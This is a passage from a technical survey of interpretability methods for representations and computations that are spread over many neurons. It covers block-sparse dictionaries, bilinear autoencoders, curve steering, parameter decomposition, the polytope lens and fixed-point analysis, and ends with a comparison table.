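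Blocks still split some shapes. Across ten training runs, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a shape usually needed one or two blocks and occasionally more than eight, though every shape fitted into one block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks did not reduce the splitting. They reduced it by selecting blocks from strongest to weakest and skipping any that overlapped too much with one already selected, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. In two real vision models, though, most concepts were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

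Fel and colleagues returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, ten neurons that each respond to one range of orientations. A single block stayed active for every orientation and recovered a closed curve. The block had 16 dimensions, but waves with one, two and three cycles per full rotation accounted for 89 percent of its variation. The two-cycle wave has the same value when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, which would explain why some neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

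Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons read from this curve. The recordings do not establish this, since ten overlapping bumps of activity would trace out a closed curve whether or not the neurons read from it. The block describes the code more compactly and reveals the waves, but it does not help explain how later layers use orientation.

Fel and colleagues also use compactness to choose the size of a block, counting the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. For example, identifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, compared with about 497 for identifying 48 of 24,576 separate directions. Larger blocks explain more of the activation but have more coordinates to transmit. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Haiku's character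 count needs six dimensions, which would make it an unusually large concept by this measure.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same design to models that control robots. It reports blocks for the robot's posture and for task progress, both of which vary continuously.

### Features that square their inputs

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) introduced another way to make a curve a single unit. An ordinary feature measures how far an activation lies along one direction. A feature in a bilinear autoencoder can instead add up squared measurements along several directions:

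$$z=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$$

With two perpendicular directions and both weights λ equal to 1, z is the squared distance from zero in their plane. It is constant on any circle centered on zero, so one feature can detect the whole circle. z does not give the position on the circle, but a researcher can find that by projecting the activation onto the directions v, which come directly from the autoencoder's weights. If the two λ have opposite signs, the feature is high when one direction is present without the other. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite activations produce the same value of z.

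In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5. Features that combined several directions gave lower reconstruction errors than features with one squared direction. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the multi-direction features well. One feature responded to years. In another, uses of the word "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee and smoking.

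The individual features remain partly arbitrary. When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favored sparsity, single features agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while the overall structure agreed by more than 90 percent for similar settings. Using units that can represent curves therefore does not guarantee a unique set of units. Dooms and colleagues left interventions to future work.

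### Steering along a curve

Researchers who already know which quantity they are looking for can fit a curve to the activations directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks.

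Steering usually moves a model's activation in a straight line from one value to another. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the line from Tuesday to Friday cuts through the interior, and its midpoint is only 22 percent of the radius from the center, where no day stands out. Moving along the circle instead passes through Wednesday and Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes by adding up how far the model's outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs along each one.

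| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve did better by a factor of 2.8 on average. With straight-line steering, probability often jumped between values that are not neighbors.

Part of this advantage comes from drawing the curve through the average activation for each intermediate answer, since inserting the average for Wednesday should make the model answer Wednesday. Only points between the averages test the curve itself. The smooth response may also depend on intervening late, at layer 28 of 32, since Gupta and colleagues found a staircase-shaped response at layer 2.

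In a less circular, reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a series of outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, although the search covered only 32 of the 64 components. They also trained a small recurrent network to predict video of a car in a valley, where every position between two others is possible. Steering along the network's curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred cars and then a jump.

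In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution's mean and spread. Activations for different means lay on one curved line, and those for different spreads lay on another.

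The researchers then moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway toward the average activation for a mean of 700. The predictions should have centered on 500 with an unchanged standard deviation of 100. Moving in a straight line produced a much wider spread, while moving along the curve kept it close to 100. A third method, which followed the directions of a series of probes for different means, worked only between about 300 and 500.

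Mixing two predictions does not automatically widen the result. These were last-layer activations, from which the model computes its output scores almost linearly, and averaging the log-probabilities of two equally wide bell curves gives another bell curve of the same width. The model's scores probably depart from the bell shape far from its center, where they have little effect on ordinary predictions but matter at the halfway point. Curve steering avoids such points, but it does not explain how the model estimates a mean from a hundred numbers, which is the distributed computation in this task.

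These methods require labeled values and a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labeled averages with a geometry learned from activations. The method reached the intended answer in all four arithmetic tasks, but its intermediate outputs were more natural than other methods' only when there were fewer possible answers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tests another nonlinear method on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini and finds that it helps most where the activations curve strongly. A straight line may therefore be good enough for nearly flat data.

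### Splitting the weights

A curve describes only activations, however well it fits them. The operation that turns one curve into another depends on the weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide the weights directly, by treating all of a network's weights as one long vector and writing that vector as a sum of parameter components. The network should need only a few of these components on any input.

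Dan Braun and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version of parameter decomposition in January 2025. It estimated the importance of each component from gradients, ran the network with only the k most important ones, and trained the components so that the output stayed the same. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three problems with it: every component took as much memory as the whole network, the method worked only when its settings, including k, were within a narrow range, and gradients are often a poor guide to importance.

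Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses rank-one subcomponents, which are smaller units than those in the earlier version of the method. Each is a matrix of the form uvᵀ, which measures an activation along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. For each input, small networks predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty on g keeps it low except for subcomponents the network needs.

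In the three-neuron layer that approximates x², the input weights (1, 1, 1) form one rank-one subcomponent, which copies x to all three neurons. The output weights (1, 2, 2) form another. This makes the one direction that affects the output a unit from the start, whereas a sparse dictionary could miss it. Neither subcomponent explains why the sum of three bent lines approximates a parabola, because that depends on the neurons' thresholds, which their biases set. The stochastic method leaves all biases together as one component that is always active.

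Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method only on toy networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks spreads 100 functions over 50 neurons, and the method recovered the functions even though no neuron belonged to just one of them. This tests the method on distributed computation, but the task suits a method that looks for rarely used parts, because each function depends on its own input and few inputs are active at once.

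### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model with what they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They train the components to meet four requirements:

- They are faithful to the weights, meaning that they add up to the original network. An extra component for each matrix holds any remainder.
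- They are minimal, so as few as possible matter on any given input.
- They are mechanistically faithful. The output must stay the same when the network keeps the important components together with any selection of the others.
- They are simple. Each subcomponent has rank one, and a further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on many inputs, because these may combine unrelated mechanisms.

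Suppose one component raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so the third requirement forces the method to count both as important. The requirement also rules out a trivial decomposition with one made-up component for each training example. Such components could reproduce every answer if only the right one were active, but not if some of the others were partly on.

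For the same reason, the method should not divide a circle into narrow ranges of angles. If a matrix that acts on the circle's plane were split into 24 subcomponents, one for each range, an activation at 30 degrees would also lie partly along the directions meant for 15 and 45 degrees. Turning those subcomponents back on would make the output too large and change its direction. Two subcomponents that together cover the plane avoid this problem.

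There are too many combinations of ablations to try them all, and random ones may miss the most damaging, so the method also searches for damaging combinations. It repeatedly adjusts how much of each unimportant subcomponent to keep, each time in the direction that most increases the error in the model's output, and then trains the decomposition to withstand the resulting ablation. The search also helps with computations made of many small contributions, because it can remove those contributions together.

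The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, mattered at each token. Providing up to four times as many subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders kept adding features as their dictionaries grew.

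The reconstruction is good but far from exact. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With random ablations the loss was 2.84, a level the model had reached after 27 percent of its training. With only the subcomponents whose importance exceeded 0.5, the loss was 3.02, a level it had reached after 8 percent. Transcoders gave clearly worse results for the same number of active parts, but the gap disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matched objectives.

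The adversarial test also shows that the decomposition is incomplete, because a long enough search can find ablations that badly damage the predictions while changing only parts the method had labeled unimportant. The divergence between the new and original predictions, where zero means no difference, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance is too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny side effects that never combine in normal use. Compact proofs give loose bounds for a similar reason. But nobody yet knows how much resistance is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

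The choice of test can greatly change the size of a circuit. After the text "< u , v", the model should predict a closing angle bracket. A circuit of 14 subcomponents did so when the researchers turned all the others off, but it failed when an adversary could turn some of them back on. A circuit that passed this adversarial test for a similar prediction had 162 subcomponents.

### Computations spread over attention heads

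In a transformer, the matrices that compare tokens cover all the attention heads in a layer, so one subcomponent can belong to more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of these subcomponents span several heads in the layer they studied. Their clearest example is attention to the previous token. One head specializes in this, but several others in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

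The decomposition found two subcomponents that together produce this behavior, one acting on the current token and the other on earlier tokens. Their combined contribution to attention is greatest at short distances, both in the specialized head and in others. Removing the current-token subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had no noticeable effect. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence for this is weaker.

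The same subcomponent also combines with one that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. Analyzing one head at a time would show only part of each of the two behaviors. Haiku's groups of boundary heads are similar and would be an obvious next test for the method.

The researchers also edited a single subcomponent to make the model complete text emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other predictions less. The edit shows that a subcomponent can be useful for controlling behavior, though the researchers say they picked this example because it looked easy.

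None of these examples involves calculating a continuous quantity. The researchers also note that their circuits show which parts influence others, but not the functions that connect them. They have only begun to study how subcomponents interact at the neurons' nonlinear functions, which is where the computation that needs explaining happens in modular addition.

### When every part is needed

Parameter decomposition depends on a network not using all of its mechanisms equally on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this because otherwise the network would have no separable parts to find. The assumption may fail for a small network that performs one calculation with all its neurons.

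The modular-addition networks of Yip and colleagues are a good example. In a family of neurons with one frequency, neuron i has a phase φᵢ and receives, up to a constant factor,

$$\cos\varphi_i\,\frac{\cos wa+\cos wb}{2}-\sin\varphi_i\,\frac{\sin wa+\sin wb}{2}$$

The two fractions are the same for every neuron in the family, so two rank-one subcomponents, one for the cosines and one for the sines, can describe the main input weights of more than a hundred neurons. With four frequencies, eight subcomponents would cover the input side of the 512-neuron layer, and eight more would cover the output side.

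However, almost every addition problem uses all eight subcomponents. If they were always needed, any other eight rank-one matrices with the same sum would meet the requirements just as well, including ones that mix the frequencies together. Training would then not favor the split that makes the layer understandable. Pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of one circle would help somewhat. For these pairs, both fractions are close to zero for that circle's frequency, so its subcomponents can be switched off without harm, which favors keeping them separate from the rest. Neither study of parameter decomposition tested whether this is enough.

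The assumption of sparse use is safer for a language model because it does many different things. Most text requires no addition, so an addition mechanism would usually be inactive and could stand out as a group. Similarly, removing Haiku's character count had little effect except where a line break came next. The method can also find mechanisms that are used often, since the two subcomponents for attending to recent tokens mattered on 97 and nearly 100 percent of tokens. But sparse use only separates one mechanism from another. If the parts within a mechanism always work together, the method can isolate the group without revealing its internal structure.

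### Linear regions and dynamics

The polytope lens, which Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses polytopes as its unit. These are flat-sided regions of activation space that arise from the network's nonlinear activation function. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as the same neurons stay on, a network of them computes a linear function plus a constant. Each polytope corresponds to one pattern of active neurons. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, the boundaries between polytopes tended to be denser where the meaning of the input changed.

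In the three-neuron example, the layer's output is x between 0 and 1, 3x − 2 between 1 and 2, and 5x − 6 above 2. This description is exact, but it gets longer as the layer approximates x² more closely. A layer with 100 thresholds takes 100 formulas to describe. The lens lists the pieces of a smooth function without the rule that relates them, much as tiling does for a curve. Attention and smooth activation functions also have no exact linear regions, so the description is only approximate for most language models.

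Neuroscientists often describe computations by how a whole population's activity changes over time. This approach suits recurrent networks, which apply the same update rule at each step, so one can search for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the method in 2013. A computer starts from states the network visits and adjusts them until one more update would barely change them. Near each point, a matrix approximates the rule and shows which small disturbances grow and which die out.

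If all disturbances around a fixed point die out, the point can store one item. If they persist in one direction and die out in all the others, the network has a line of nearly fixed points, which can hold a continuous value. In 2013, Valerio Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network to judge either the motion or the color of moving dots, depending on a cue. They found that the network accumulated the relevant evidence along such lines, so no single neuron has to represent the total.

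The mathematics is clearest when the matrix of connections between neurons has rank one. If the connection from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ/N, and neuron j receives the input u with weight bⱼ, a single number κ summarizes the state that the network carries forward:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j\,\sigma(m_j\kappa_t+b_ju_t)$$

For large N, this average approaches an integral over the distribution of the weights m, n and b. Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic developed a theory of such low-rank networks in 2018. Like the integral over phases in modular addition, their theory replaces a long list of neurons with a distribution and explains how the network computes the result as well as where it is stored.

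Transformers have no direct counterpart to fixed points, because each layer has its own weights and attention can return to any earlier token. Low-rank structure may carry over more easily. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) returns to the motion and color task and compares ways of dividing the activity into parts by removing one part at a time. When the subspaces were not required to be perpendicular, removing one impaired motion decisions more than color decisions, and removing the other did the reverse. Groups of neurons and perpendicular subspaces showed almost no separation between the two judgments. The effect grew as the subspaces expanded to 15 dimensions, even though a single direction can be enough to predict a variable. The network may therefore need many directions, of which those that make a quantity easiest to read are only a small part.

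The table compares these approaches with the integral over phases, which remains the most complete explanation of a smooth operation by many neurons.

| Method | Unit | Needs a known quantity? | What it explains | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse dictionary | Small subspace | No | Representation | Large image generator (SDXL) and robot models |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Sum of squared projections | No | Representation | Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters |
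| Curve fitting and steering | Curve through average activations | Usually | Representation and its effect on the output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one part of a weight matrix | No | Which weights an operation uses, but not its nonlinear steps | Language model with 67 million parameters |
| Polytope lens | Region where the network is linear | No | Operation, one linear piece at a time | Image classifiers and language models |
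| Dynamical-systems analysis | Fixed points or low-rank dynamics | Only to interpret the result | Operation | Small recurrent networks |
| Integral over phases | Family of neurons with one frequency | Yes | Operation | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons |
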